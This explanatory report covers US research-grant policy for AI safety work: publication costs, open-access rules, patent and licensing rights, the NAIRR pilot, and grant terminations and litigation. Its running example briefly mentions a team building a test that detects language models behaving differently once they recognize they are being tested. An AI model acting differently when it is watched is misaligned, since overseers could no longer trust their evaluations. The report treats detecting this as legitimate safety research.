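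Under the conference rule, a team could still post a preprint without travelling, so AI results would not be kept secret. But the rule would make peer review at the main venues harder to use, which matters in safety research because a mistaken claim that a model is safe could lead people to rely on an unsafe model. Researchers would also lose conversations in which they explain practical details left out of the paper.

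### A three-year budget

Suppose the language-model team wins a three-year NSF award of $154,000 a year, the median according to FAS, for a total of $462,000. The team publishes six papers, close to FAS's average. Two are journal articles with a fee of $3,104 each, the higher of the NIH figures. The other four appear at conferences that charge no publication fee. The team sends one member to each conference, at an assumed $2,500 per trip for travel, lodging and registration. The example leaves out indirect costs.

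| | Current rules | Proposed rules, with no approvals | Proposed rules, with every cost approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two journal fees ($6,208)** | The grant pays | The team finds the money elsewhere or avoids the fees | The grant pays |
| **Four conference trips ($10,000)** | The grant pays | The team finds the money elsewhere or stays at home | The grant pays |
| **Charged to the grant** | $16,208 | $0 | $16,208 |
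| **Left for the research** | $445,792 | $462,000 | $445,792 |

Publishing takes about 3.5 per cent of the award under the current rules. Without approvals, the team would have another $16,208 of grant money to spend on computing or salaries, but would need to raise that amount elsewhere to publish in the same way.

If both journals allowed free deposit, the team could meet its public-access duty without paying the $6,208 in fees. It would then need only $10,000 from elsewhere, all of it for conferences. A biology team that published six journal articles at the same price would start with a larger bill, $18,624, but could avoid all of it if its journals allowed free deposit. The AI team cannot avoid the expense of attending a conference that requires attendance.

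If one of the AI team's journal articles appeared in *Nature* with open access, the two fees would total $15,954, or $25,954 with travel. The *Nature* fee alone would cost more than all four conference trips, and OMB has the best reason to question this kind of expense.

If the requests were approved, the only change for the team would be the added paperwork. The six requests would take 6 to 12 hours over three years if each took the one or two hours that FAS assumes for publication fees. A late answer could do more damage, because the team might miss a registration deadline and have to withdraw its paper.

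### Horizon Europe's terms

The European Union limits what it pays in a different way. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires immediate open access in its standard grant agreement. Researchers must deposit the published version of each peer-reviewed paper, or the accepted manuscript, in a trusted repository by publication. The paper must normally carry a licence that lets others reuse it. Researchers must also keep enough rights to comply, so an author who signs those rights away to a publisher could break the terms of the grant.

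The agreement also goes further than NSF towards requiring researchers to report what they find. Grantees must disseminate their results as soon as feasible, unless they need to protect intellectual property, security or other legitimate interests. Because this covers results in general, not only significant findings, a team would find it harder to justify not reporting a failed experiment. Grantees could meet this duty with a public technical report rather than a journal article. Data must be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which gives a safety team a clear basis for withholding dangerous data.

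A Horizon Europe grant can cover publication fees only in venues that are fully open access. It cannot cover fees at hybrid journals, which sell subscriptions and also charge authors to make their articles free to read. The rule is meant to prevent public money from paying the same journal twice, once for open access and again through public libraries' subscriptions. Researchers may still publish in a hybrid journal, but they have to pay any fee from another source or deposit the manuscript in a repository for free.

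Under these terms, the grant could pay the whole $6,208 in the example if both journals were fully open access, half if one was, and nothing if both were hybrid. It could not pay the $12,850 for *Nature*, which is a hybrid journal. The rule limits which kind of journal the grant can pay, but not how much a fully open-access journal may charge. Its advantage over OMB's proposal is that researchers can tell whether their grant will cover a fee before submitting a paper, without asking an official.

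## Who owns the results and who benefits

Anyone can read a free paper, but a patent may stop them from using the method in it. The rules on who can use a grant's results differ for inventions, written work and data, and are mostly separate from the rules on public access.

### Inventions and the Bayh-Dole Act

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university that makes an invention with federal money may keep the patent rights. GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) explains that the university can develop the invention itself or license it to a company. The patent must state that the government supported the work. Congress wanted companies to turn more of these inventions into products, and a company is more willing to pay for development if its rivals cannot copy the result. The Act covers grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts,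 but not the agreements known as "other transactions", so NSF and an X-Lab can negotiate their own patent terms.

The government keeps a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. If the fog-detector team's university patented the detector and gave one carmaker an exclusive licence, the Army could still put the detector in its trucks without paying royalties, but a rival carmaker could not put it in family cars.

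Agencies also have "march-in rights". The agency that funded an invention can make the patent owner or exclusive licensee license it to somebody else on reasonable terms, and can issue the licence itself if they refuse. It needs at least one of four grounds:

- Nobody is taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
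- The owner or licensee is not meeting a public-use requirement in federal regulations.
- The owner or licensee has not followed the Act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

The health or safety ground for marching in might apply to a method that one AI developer withheld from the rest of the industry, but no agency has ever marched in. GAO counted about a dozen requests, mostly about the prices of drugs and other medical technologies, and agencies refused them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. The health department replied in 2023 that the drug was already widely available and marching in would not be an effective way to lower its price, given the lengthy procedure and the remaining life of the patents. An AI method may be obsolete within a couple of years, so a slow procedure would help even less.

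In December 2023, NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to use march-in rights. About 91 per cent of the 51,762 comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. Two years later, NIST had no timeline for finishing the guidance. March-in rights may still be useful as a threat, as several people told GAO, but nobody can measure that effect because no agency has used them.

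March-in rights also apply only to patents. They do not help outsiders when a company restricts access through secrecy or copyright, and much of an AI team's output is code, text and data.

### Copyright and data

Section 200.315 of the Uniform Guidance (eCFR, *Intangible property*) lets grant recipients hold the copyright in what they create. The agency keeps a free, permanent right to reproduce, publish or use the work "for Federal purposes", and to let others do so. Authors Alliance's *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy* (2024) calls this the Federal Purpose License. The license lets agencies require researchers to deposit their work in a public repository, which gives them a legal basis for requiring free access to papers.

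The government may obtain and publish the data produced under a grant, and let others use the data for federal purposes. If an agency relies on published findings from the grant to make a legally binding rule, the public can request the underlying data under the Freedom of Information Act. This right does not cover trade secrets, drafts or private information about people.

The section does not define "Federal purposes". An agency could reasonably give the language-model team's test to a contractor that checks models for the government. A company that wanted to sell a product containing the test should get a licence from the university rather than rely on the government's.

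Procurement contracts usually give the government more rights than grants do. The standard data clause for civilian agencies, FAR 52.227-14, has long given it "unlimited rights" in most data first produced under a contract, so it can use the data or pass them to others for any purpose, including a commercial one. The contractor normally needs permission to claim copyright, except in academic articles, though agencies can waive this requirement for university research. In defence contracts, the government's rights depend more on who paid for the development.

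A contract could therefore make a safety test more widely available than a grant would, if the agency chose to publish it. But an agency that ordered the test for its own use may have little interest in publishing it.

### A test, a dataset and a model

By the end of its grant, the language-model team has produced a safety test, a dataset and a fine-tuned model. The test consists of questions and the code that runs them. The dataset contains conversations, labelled by students, in which models behaved differently once they recognized a test. To make the fine-tuned model, the team took a downloadable model and trained it further to detect this behaviour in other models.

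| | Who owns it | Who may use it | Can a company build it into a closed product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety test** | Usually the university, which may also be able to patent a new method | The government for federal purposes; others under the university's licence | Yes, under a permissive licence; other licences may require the company to share its code |
| **Dataset** | The university owns any copyright in the selection and labels; nobody owns the bare facts | The government can obtain and publish it; others need to follow the university's licence and any terms on the original text | Yes, if those terms allow commercial use |
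| **Fine-tuned model** | The university owns any rights in its changes; the original developer keeps its own | Anyone who follows both licences; the government has no greater rights to the original model than its licence gives | Only if both licences allow it |

Code published online is still under copyright, so other people need a licence from the owner to reuse it. Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a company could copy the test into a closed product as long as it kept the required notices. Under a copyleft licence such as the GNU General Public License, a company that distributed a program containing the test would have to share that program's source code. It could still run the test internally without sharing anything, which is probably how most developers would use it.

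Copyright protects the team's code and wording but not its ideas. A company that disliked the licence could read the paper and write its own version of the test, unless the university had patented the method.

If some of the conversations in the dataset came from a commercial model, the developer's terms may forbid using them to train a competing system. If a company ignored those terms and trained a closed model on the data, outsiders would struggle to prove it.

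The team's choice of base model affects who can use the fine-tuned model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows closed commercial products. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A team that started from Llama could therefore produce a safety tool that the largest developers, whose systems affect the most people, might not be free to adopt. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that this variety of licences makes open models harder to reuse. The team would do well to check the licence before training.

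### The government's claim on patent income

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government should get a share of universities' revenue from federally funded patents, according to Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025). The share under discussion was half. On 24 September, NIST, part of Lutnick's department, issued a broad funding notice under which recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue with the department (Physics Today, 2025). Lutnick also accused Harvard of breaking its duties under the Bayh-Dole Act, including the duty to take effective steps towards putting inventions to practical use.

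A lawyers' analysis on Mondaq pointed out in January 2026 that the claim was to income, not ownership. A simple argument for the claim is that taxpayers bear the risk of research and should share in the rewards. But the Act is an obstacle because it requires universities to share royalties with the inventors and to spend what is left, after costs, on research or education.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America's Innovation Engine* (2025) objected that most university licensing offices already lose money. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the government gets 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half of all university royalties. This shows that the royalties are small compared with the tax revenue, but not how much of that revenue the government would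 lose by claiming them.

Requiring universities to share patent revenue could change what they do with a safety method. If a patent costs $30,000 and would bring in $50,000, the university gains $20,000 by applying for it. If it had to give up half the revenue, it would lose $5,000. It might then publish the method without a patent, which would benefit other developers. But if the method needed expensive development, companies might be unwilling to take it on without exclusive rights.

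A revenue share could also lead an agency to prefer research that earns royalties over a free safety test.

### Who gains from an open result

Even if the team releases everything under permissive licences, some groups will benefit much more than others. AI developers can benefit fastest because they already have the engineers, chips and models. The university gains papers, trained students and a better reputation. The government gets a test that its agencies can use. The public gets a lower risk of harm, but only if developers act on the results.

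Other countries get the methods developed under a US grant without paying for it, but the United States also benefits from research done abroad. Taufer and colleagues quote Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, as saying that the best way to learn about large language models was now to read papers by Chinese companies.

Many open results are hardly used. About 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues cite, and users tend to move quickly to newer models. A grant-funded model may therefore have few users by the time its grant ends, and perhaps no one will have the money to maintain it.

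Using an open result can be expensive. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models differ from ordinary open-source software because training, running and maintaining an advanced model costs far more than distributing a program. Even running a test can be costly. A test with 10,000 questions, 20 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt uses a billion tokens, which costs $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. A large developer could easily afford that, but a doctoral student might have to give up the experiment.

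Taufer and colleagues point out that academics, small businesses, non-profits and local governments often lack the necessary computing power, staff or money. Money does not always solve the problem, because anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, but only people with access to its internal workings can check whether it has recognized a test in ways that its answers don't reveal. If the developer refuses that access, outsiders cannot use even an open inspection method on the model.

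*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that governments save money when they adopt open models instead of building their own, but do not automatically gain the knowledge to change or replace those models. It recommends that they have an exit plan.

### The National AI Research Resource pilot

The United States has tried to reduce this inequality through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and models. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and many companies and non-profits. NSF said the pilot would initially support research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and uses of AI in areas such as healthcare.

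The companies' contributions varied widely. According to FedScoop, NVIDIA offered $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its cloud service. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, plus up to $250,000 for colleges that mainly serve Black and other minority students. Anthropic offered 10 researchers access to its models. According to NSF, Voltage Park, a cloud computing company, later contributed a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

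The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, according to NSF. If Voltage Park's contribution had been split equally among 800 projects, each would have received 1,250 chip-hours, or about six and a half days on a server with eight chips. That is enough to fine-tune a small model or run many tests, but far too little to build a leading model. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024.

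These donations help researchers who would otherwise go without, but they also benefit the donors. Researchers learn to use NVIDIA's chips or Microsoft's cloud, and may keep buying them later. Credits also cost a company less than their face value if its machines would otherwise have stood idle. The companies also choose how much access to give, which is a more serious problem for safety research. Ten researchers with access to Anthropic's models could do useful work, but they are a small group to rely on for independent scrutiny.

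Public money makes NAIRR less dependent on donors. Taufer and colleagues complained in 2025 that Congress had not fully authorized or funded it, and warned that a one-time purchase of chips would soon be obsolete. NSF has since chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a permanent operations centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to widen access to computing. These investments should help more people use open results, but they do not require any company to open its models to inspection.

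### Whether open grants subsidize rich companies

If the biggest developers are best placed to use open safety research, a taxpayer might reasonably ask why those companies don't pay for it. They can afford to, and they will sell the products the research improves. In the earlier three-developer example, the public pays $9 million for research from which the companies gain $12 million.

Some officials in Britain share this concern about publicly funded AI in general. The Stack's *UK.gov wants an almost open license for public AI projects* reported that government specialists were working with other countries on a new licence for their code. It would let anyone examine the code but limit free use to charities and organizations close to the public sector. The licence would prevent companies from simply taking the work and selling it back to the government, and taxpayers would benefit from any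 commercial use.

The main reply is that the grant is meant to get rich companies to adopt the results. A safety method protects the most people when the developers with the most users adopt it. NSF says it aims to put the knowledge it pays for "into the hands of the American enterprise".

Charging for the method could defeat that purpose. Suppose it would save a developer $2 million, cost $1 million to install and prevent $20 million of harm to other people. The developer would gain $1 million if the method were free, but would lose $500,000 if the university charged $1.5 million for a licence. It would refuse to buy the licence, so the university would collect nothing and the harm would not be prevented. A fee of $500,000 would still leave the developer with a gain, but the university does not know what the method is worth to the developer.

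The reply is convincing for research that mostly benefits outsiders. It is much weaker for research that mainly makes a product sell better, such as a fix for hallucinations, because developers would pay for that themselves. The British licence makes more sense for a tool that helps civil servants process forms than for a method that prevents disasters. Agencies can also reduce the subsidy without restricting the results, by choosing projects that companies neglect or by asking companies to share the cost in advance, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project.

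### What happened when federal funding fell

Governments could also leave more university research to private funders. In 2004, the US government cut the university computer science budget of its defence research agency, DARPA, from $214 million to $123 million, and gave growing corporate funding as one reason. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) cites this decision and examines how such cuts affect researchers' output.

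The study linked records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 to patents, biomedical publications and confidential tax and employment data. It then looked for narrow fields in which total federal funding had suddenly fallen by at least 40 per cent and later recovered. Because the cuts were temporary, they were more likely to reflect politics than a loss of scientific promise. The study compared about 1,300 people who had depended on 61 such fields with about 16,700 from 210 fields that had no cut of that size. Before the cuts, the two groups' federal funding had followed similar trends.

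| Outcome after a cut | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| A researcher's federal funding | Fell by about 28 per cent |
| Total funding | Fell by 14 per cent |
| Private funding, in fields that had any | Rose by 29 per cent |
| Chance of founding or joining a brand-new high-tech company in a given year | Fell by about 80 per cent of the average |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
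| Number of publications | Fell by about 15 per cent |

The cuts had a large relative effect on start-ups but a small absolute one, because few researchers start companies in any year. The average chance was 0.23 per cent, and the cuts reduced it by 0.18 percentage points. The lost papers tended to be more basic and more heavily cited, and the additional patents tended to be narrower and less cited.

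Babina and colleagues think patents increased mainly because private sponsors want to own the results. A shortage of money alone would not explain the increase. When a private company held one of these researchers' patents, that company had also funded the research in over 40 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance. The contracts they examined gave corporate sponsors broad rights, whereas federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a company.

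Public funding can reduce patenting by the scientists it supports and still increase patenting by companies that read their papers. Babina and colleagues counted patents on which the university researchers were inventors. Azoulay and colleagues, who found that medical grants lead to more patents, counted patents held by companies across a whole research area, and many of those patents built on published science.

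The study is strong evidence that the source of funding affects openness, but the effect is less certain in AI. The publication data cover only biomedicine, and the year-by-year estimates for publications are noisy. AI companies have also published a lot of their own research. A permanent cut could have different effects from a temporary one, since researchers and companies would have longer to adjust.

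### "Public money, public AI"

Federal grants let researchers share their work but also let universities restrict access to it. Linåker and colleagues propose "public money, public AI", under which governments would require publicly funded AI research to use permissive licences and release its main data, code, models and documentation. They base this and other recommendations on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The interviews are useful evidence of how these projects work, but they do not test whether a licensing rule would produce more public benefit.

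Under the rule, small developers could use the language-model team's test without negotiating with the university, and researchers could combine it with other tools without checking a different set of restrictions each time. Governments can also supply this kind of tool directly, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with Inspect, an open-source framework for safety evaluations.

The commercial objection comes from the reasoning behind the Bayh-Dole Act. A company may refuse to pay to turn a prototype into a product if its rivals can use the same prototype for free. This is a serious problem for drugs, which need expensive trials, but usually a smaller one for a safety test that already works. A fog sensor falls in between, because a carmaker might have to spend heavily to make it reliable enough for the road.

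An agency could require open licences on code and text fairly easily, but under the Bayh-Dole Act it can take away a university's right to keep a patent only in limited circumstances. Requiring Apache 2.0 for code can raise the same problem, because that licence also covers certain patents. A team cannot release what it does not own, such as a company's confidential data or a base model with a restrictive licence, so a strict release requirement might stop it from working with either.

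Misuse is a harder objection to requiring grantees to release every model. A safety team studying deception might train a model to deceive people, and the requirement would make that model available to anyone. A licence could forbid harmful uses, but criminals would ignore it. Such a licence would also not be open source in the usual sense, which rules out restrictions on how people use the software. Linåker and colleagues were struck by how rarely safety came up in their findings, so their interviews offer little guidance on which models should be exempt.

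A funder could make open licences the default and let teams request exceptions for dangerous material, test questions that need to stay secret, and inventions that need costly development. It should also plan for after the grant ends. *Europe and Open Source AI* warns that publicly funded assets need protection if another organization acquires or restructures their owner. An open licence generally keeps the released version available, but a new owner could close later versions. A safety test that nobody updates may also stop working on the newest models.

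## When the government can end a grant

A grant that ends early can leave the team with nothing to release under an open licence. If NSF ends the language-model team's three-year, $462,000 award halfway through, the team's options depend on the reason NSF gives.

NSF can end a grant if the research team breaks its terms, for example by never filing its reports. Federal rules call this noncompliance. In a discretionary termination, the agency ends a grant because it no longer wants to fund it, even though the team has done nothing wrong.

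### A power borrowed from procurement

Government purchasers have long had a similar power, called termination for convenience. If the Army orders 10,000 radios and needs only 4,000, it can cancel the rest. It pays for the finished radios, the reasonable costs of stopping and usually a fair profit on the work done, but not the profit the supplier expected on the other 6,000. Courts rarely interfere unless the agency acted in bad faith or abused its discretion.

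The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants agencies to have much the same power over grants as they have over contracts. It argues that the government is no less responsible for taxpayers' money when it awards a grant.

However, the Army buys radios for its own use and can judge whether it still needs them, whereas most of the people who would use a free safety test have no part in NSF's decision. A supplier can also charge more to cover the risk of cancellation, but a grant recipient normally can't because it isn't allowed to profit from the award.

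### Three versions of the rule

In 2020, OMB added changing priorities to the Uniform Guidance as a reason for terminating a grant. OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) put the new rule into effect on 13 August, three months before most of that year's other changes, and linked the revisions to better stewardship and value for money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023) shows that changing priorities were originally a separate ground for termination. Since a later revision, an agency using this ground relies on the terms of the award.

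The current wording, in the eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, lets an agency use those terms to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The agency must state all its termination provisions clearly in the award. Executive Order 14332 and OMB's proposed rewrite would both go further:

| | Current 200.340(a)(4) | Executive Order 14332 | Proposed 200.340(a)(2) |
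|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason for ending the award** | It no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | Convenience, including when it no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest | The agency's interest, including when it does not serve programme goals, agency priorities or the national interest |
| **Whose priorities count** | The text does not say whether later priorities count | Suggests current ones | Expressly those at the time of termination |
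| **Must awards include the power?** | No, but the agency needs the term in order to use it | Tells agencies to add it to discretionary awards | Yes, with limited exceptions |
| **Status** | In force | In force as an instruction to agencies | Blocked until at least 11 December |

The main disagreement about the current rule is over the words "no longer". Suppose NSF funded the language-model team because it wanted better tests for deception, and new leaders would rather spend the money on AI for factories. On a narrow reading, the award still serves the goals for which NSF made it, so NSF can end it only if something has gone wrong with the project. On a broad reading, NSF can end the award because it no longer fits the agency's current priorities. OMB's proposal would settle this in favor of the broad reading for future awards by referring to priorities "as they exist at the time of the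 termination".

OMB says the 2020 version already allowed for changes of this kind and that it is only clarifying the rule. The law firm Crowell's *Grant Slam* (2025) took the executive order as an effective admission that most existing agreements did not allow such terminations. That goes a little too far, because a government can clarify an existing power to avoid lawsuits. But the order also required agencies to report how much of their funding was awarded on terms that included this power, which suggests the White House did not know.

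The order also applies to existing grants. According to Inside Government Contracts, another law firm's blog, it directs agencies to revise current awards to allow immediate termination and to include the new terms in all future amendments. A university can normally refuse a change to an existing award, but in practice it may have little choice. If NSF pays an award in yearly instalments and attaches the new term to the amendment that releases the second year's money, the university must accept the term to receive that money.

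The proposed rule would exempt money that recipients are entitled to by statute, such as formula grants, and certain Commerce Department awards, including subsidies for semiconductor plants. A company building a chip factory could therefore keep a protection that a university with an AI research grant would not have.

### Notice, appeal and costs

Under OMB's proposal, a recipient accused of breaking the rules would have more opportunity to defend itself than one that had done nothing wrong:

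| | Termination for breach | Discretionary termination |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Written notice, normally with reasons | Written notice with a brief summary of the reasons, which may cover a whole class of awards |
| **Chance to object** | The agency must let the recipient challenge the decision | None required; the recipient may submit a statement of its costs |
| **Public record** | The agency reports the breach in a federal database, where it stays for five years | No report of a breach |
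| **Costs after the termination date** | Commitments made properly beforehand, if the recipient tries to reduce them | The same, plus any later costs the agency chooses to allow |

OMB says it treats termination for breach differently from termination over agency priorities because a breach damages the recipient's record and depends on disputed facts, while a recipient is poorly placed to tell an agency what the agency's priorities are. This is sensible when the agency has changed its priorities, but works less well when an official has misunderstood the project. An official might mistake a study of "bias" in a neural network, which can be a purely statistical term, for a study of racial politics. The recipient could correct that mistake in a two-page reply, but the agency would not have to read it.

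Suppose the language-model team has spent $231,000 when the termination notice arrives. It has also signed a contract for $20,000 of computing that it can't cancel, and ordered $12,000 of data labelling that it can cancel for a $1,000 fee. NSF would normally have to cover the $20,000 and the $1,000, because the team made both commitments before it knew about the termination. If the team needed another $30,000 to finish its main experiment, NSF could refuse, leaving the experiment unfinished after $252,000 of NSF funding.

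OMB would also require recipients who make a commitment they cannot cancel to explain why they could not have arranged it differently. This would give universities a reason to avoid long commitments, such as buying a year of computing at a discount or promising a doctoral student three years of support. Cancellable arrangements save money if the grant ends early but may cost more if it doesn't.

An agency could also suspend an award for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agreed. During that time the recipient would have to keep its costs down. NSF would have to consider extending the schedule afterwards, but would not have to extend it.

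### Which agencies have changed their terms

NSF has had the priorities clause since 2020, so it did not need the executive order to terminate grants at its discretion. When NSF revised its grant manual in December 2025, it listed 16 changes, and none concerned termination. It has since dropped a plan to make its grants easier to cancel.

The health department, which includes NIH, had its own termination rule, which did not mention agency priorities. The department has since been moving to the Uniform Guidance, which does mention them. The Education Department wants to add termination for convenience to its own regulations. It ended more than $2 billion in ongoing grants in 2025, "with courts often objecting", according to Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants*. Agencies report on their terms to OMB and not to the public, so a complete list is hard to compile.

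### NSF's terminations in 2025

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Trump administration has ended billions of dollars' worth of awards across the government, often because they did not fit its policies, and has frequently used termination clauses to do so.

In April 2025, NSF began ending large numbers of awards that it said did not match its priorities, and named work on diversity and on misinformation as examples. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. By the summer it had ended more than 1,500 awards worth roughly a billion dollars in total, a large share of it for science education.

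Misinformation research, some of which counts as AI safety work, had political opponents well before 2025. In February 2024, staff of a House Judiciary subcommittee accused NSF of paying for automated tools to censor people online. Supporters replied that a tool for checking claims doesn't stop anyone from making them. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a social media company could use the same software to label a post or to delete it.

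NSF's totals do not show how many of the cancelled projects involved AI, and any count would have the same problem as estimates of safety spending.

NSF told recipients that its decisions were final and that they could not appeal to the agency. Some went to court instead.

### Which court hears the case

A district court, the ordinary federal trial court, can set aside an unlawful agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Tucker Act sends most claims for money under government contracts to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. A dispute over a terminated grant can fit either description. The research team would usually prefer the district court, which can order the agency to restore the grant while the work can still go on. The Court of Federal Claims mostly awards money afterwards, when a doctoral student on the project may already have left.

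In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states sued after the department ended grants for training teachers. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the department could stop paying while the case continued. The majority thought the states were probably trying to enforce a contract, a kind of claim the district court would have no power to hear.

In *NIH v. American Public Health Association* that August, the court considered a district judge's ruling that had struck down both the termination of hundreds of research grants and the internal guidance behind it. One five-to-four majority put the ruling on the grants on hold, and a different one left the ruling on the guidance in place, with only Justice Amy Coney Barrett in both. Researchers may therefore have to challenge a policy in one court and claim the money they lost under it in another.

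Both decisions were emergency orders that predicted the likely outcome without a full hearing, but lower courts have had to give them weight. In September 2025, a judge in Washington declined to order NSF to restore grants in a case brought by the American Association of Physics Teachers and others.

Researchers at the University of California did better in *Thakur v. Trump*. In June 2025 a judge ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants, and in August an appeals court refused to put that order on hold. The researchers were suing on their own behalf, and because the legal recipient of a university grant is the university, they had no contract of their own to take to the Court of Federal Claims. When NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA that summer, the same judge ruled that NSF could not avoid her order by calling the terminations suspensions.

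OMB says that recipients who think a termination is unlawful can go to the Court of Federal Claims, but some judges there have held that an award is not a contract they can enforce if it gives the government no direct benefit. Federal law tells agencies to use grants when they are not mainly buying something for themselves, so an award that is correctly made as a grant is the kind most exposed to this argument. Both courts could turn a university away, the district court because it considers the grant too much like a contract and the Court of Federal Claims because it doesn't consider the grant enough like one.

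### When the reason is what a researcher said

The Constitution limits the government's power to use grants to control speech, but the limit depends on whether the speech is part of the funded work.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The organizations running them could still offer that counselling through separate projects funded with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme would pay for, but it could not use the money to make the groups profess a belief as their own.

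OMB relies on this distinction to defend the proposed bans on using grants for certain diversity and gender activities. It argues that the government, as a patron, may choose which ideas to pay for, as long as recipients remain free to express other ideas outside the award.

It is fairly clear that NSF can close its programme on misinformation and start one on robotics, but cannot end a professor's fog-detection grant because the professor criticized the president in a newspaper. Cases between these two are harder. Suppose the language-model team finds a serious fault in a system that the government has just bought, and NSF ends the grant a week after the paper appears. The government can cite *Rust* because the paper is part of the funded work, but NSF set out to fund a test of models and did not ask for a favourable result.

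Universities have some extra protection. The Supreme Court said in *Rust* that they are a traditional place for free expression, where the government's power to control speech through funding conditions is limited. Later in 1991, Stanford University challenged an NIH contract for artificial heart research that would have required its researchers to get permission before discussing preliminary results. A district judge, relying partly on the Court's statement about universities, held that this requirement was unconstitutional. The decision is a helpful precedent for safety researchers, but other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

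In the biggest recent case, a district judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had unlawfully cut off more than $2 billion of Harvard University's research money in retaliation for the university's refusal to accept demands about how it was run and what it taught. The judge kept the free-speech claim but held that the Court of Federal Claims should hear a separate claim that the government had given poor reasons for the terminations. The government appealed.

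Harvard could use public letters and statements as evidence. A small team with a two-sentence notice about "agency priorities" would find it much harder to show why its grant had really ended. OMB's proposal requires agencies to give a reason for each discretionary termination beyond citing the clause, but one explanation could cover hundreds of awards.

Another part of the proposal is more worrying for safety research. Many researchers are subrecipients, who receive federal grant money through another institution. That institution would have to ensure that its subrecipients did nothing that "could significantly damage the reputation" of the agency or the federal government. If the agency decided that such damage had occurred, it could have the subrecipient's funding ended or cancel the whole award. The text makes no exception for accurate research, so a team could lose its funding for exposing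 a dangerous fault in a government AI system.

### The case for stewardship

Agencies need a way to stop failing projects. The government holds tax revenue "in trust for the American people", according to the White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. A trustee should not keep paying for a useless project just because it once looked promising. OMB considered stricter screening before awards and closer monitoring after them, but decided that neither removed the need to end some awards early.

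This argument is stronger for AI research because the field moves so fast. A three-year project on how models recognize that they are being tested could become irrelevant in its second year if developers start building models differently. Elected governments also have a legitimate interest in changing direction. If an agency could never end an award early, a departing administration could commit its successor to years of projects that voters had rejected.

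The weakness of the argument is that unfinished research is usually worth little, so it is better to reject a project before it starts than to drop it partway through. Suppose the language-model team's completed result will be worth $1 million to the public. Halfway through, NSF can get that result by spending another $231,000, a return of $4.33 per additional dollar. An identical new project would cost the full $462,000 and return $2.16 per dollar. NSF should therefore switch only if the expected value of the old project has fallen by more than half, or if the new one is at least twice as good. The costs of winding down the old project make switching even harder to justify.

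New evidence can easily meet that test. If early experiments cut the chance of success from near certainty to 40 per cent, the remaining money would return $1.73 per dollar, and NSF should end the grant. A mild change of priorities wouldn't justify ending it. The proposed rule allows termination in both situations without requiring an agency to make this comparison, and would let an agency weigh its priorities even when deciding whether to pay for an orderly end.

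In *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that the administration has already cancelled grants over matters unrelated to their purpose, including political disputes, and that the rule would make this routine. The center is a committed opponent of the rule, but the Harvard ruling supports its concern. Officials can use the same power to stop a failed project or to punish a critic, and a vague standard makes it hard for a court to tell which they are doing.

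### Whether researchers change what they study

Boston University told OMB that the 2025 terminations had led its researchers to cut staff, stop collecting data and abandon projects midway, according to BU Today's *BU Leaders Ask Federal Government to Reconsider Changes* (2026). The university was arguing against the new rule and gave no totals, but labs that lose funding do lay people off, and nobody seriously disputes that this happened.

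According to the same letter, the proposed rule would make long-term planning harder, especially for researchers early in their careers. That may be right, but it is a forecast, as are most of the public comments on the rule. *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines* (Sweet, 2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the rule. This shows how unpopular the rule is among those who responded, but not how researchers would behave under it.

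Surveys from the period are not much better evidence. In a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, three-quarters of about 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the United States. *Nature*'s readers chose whether to answer, and the most worried had the most reason to respond. Many people who consider emigrating also end up staying.

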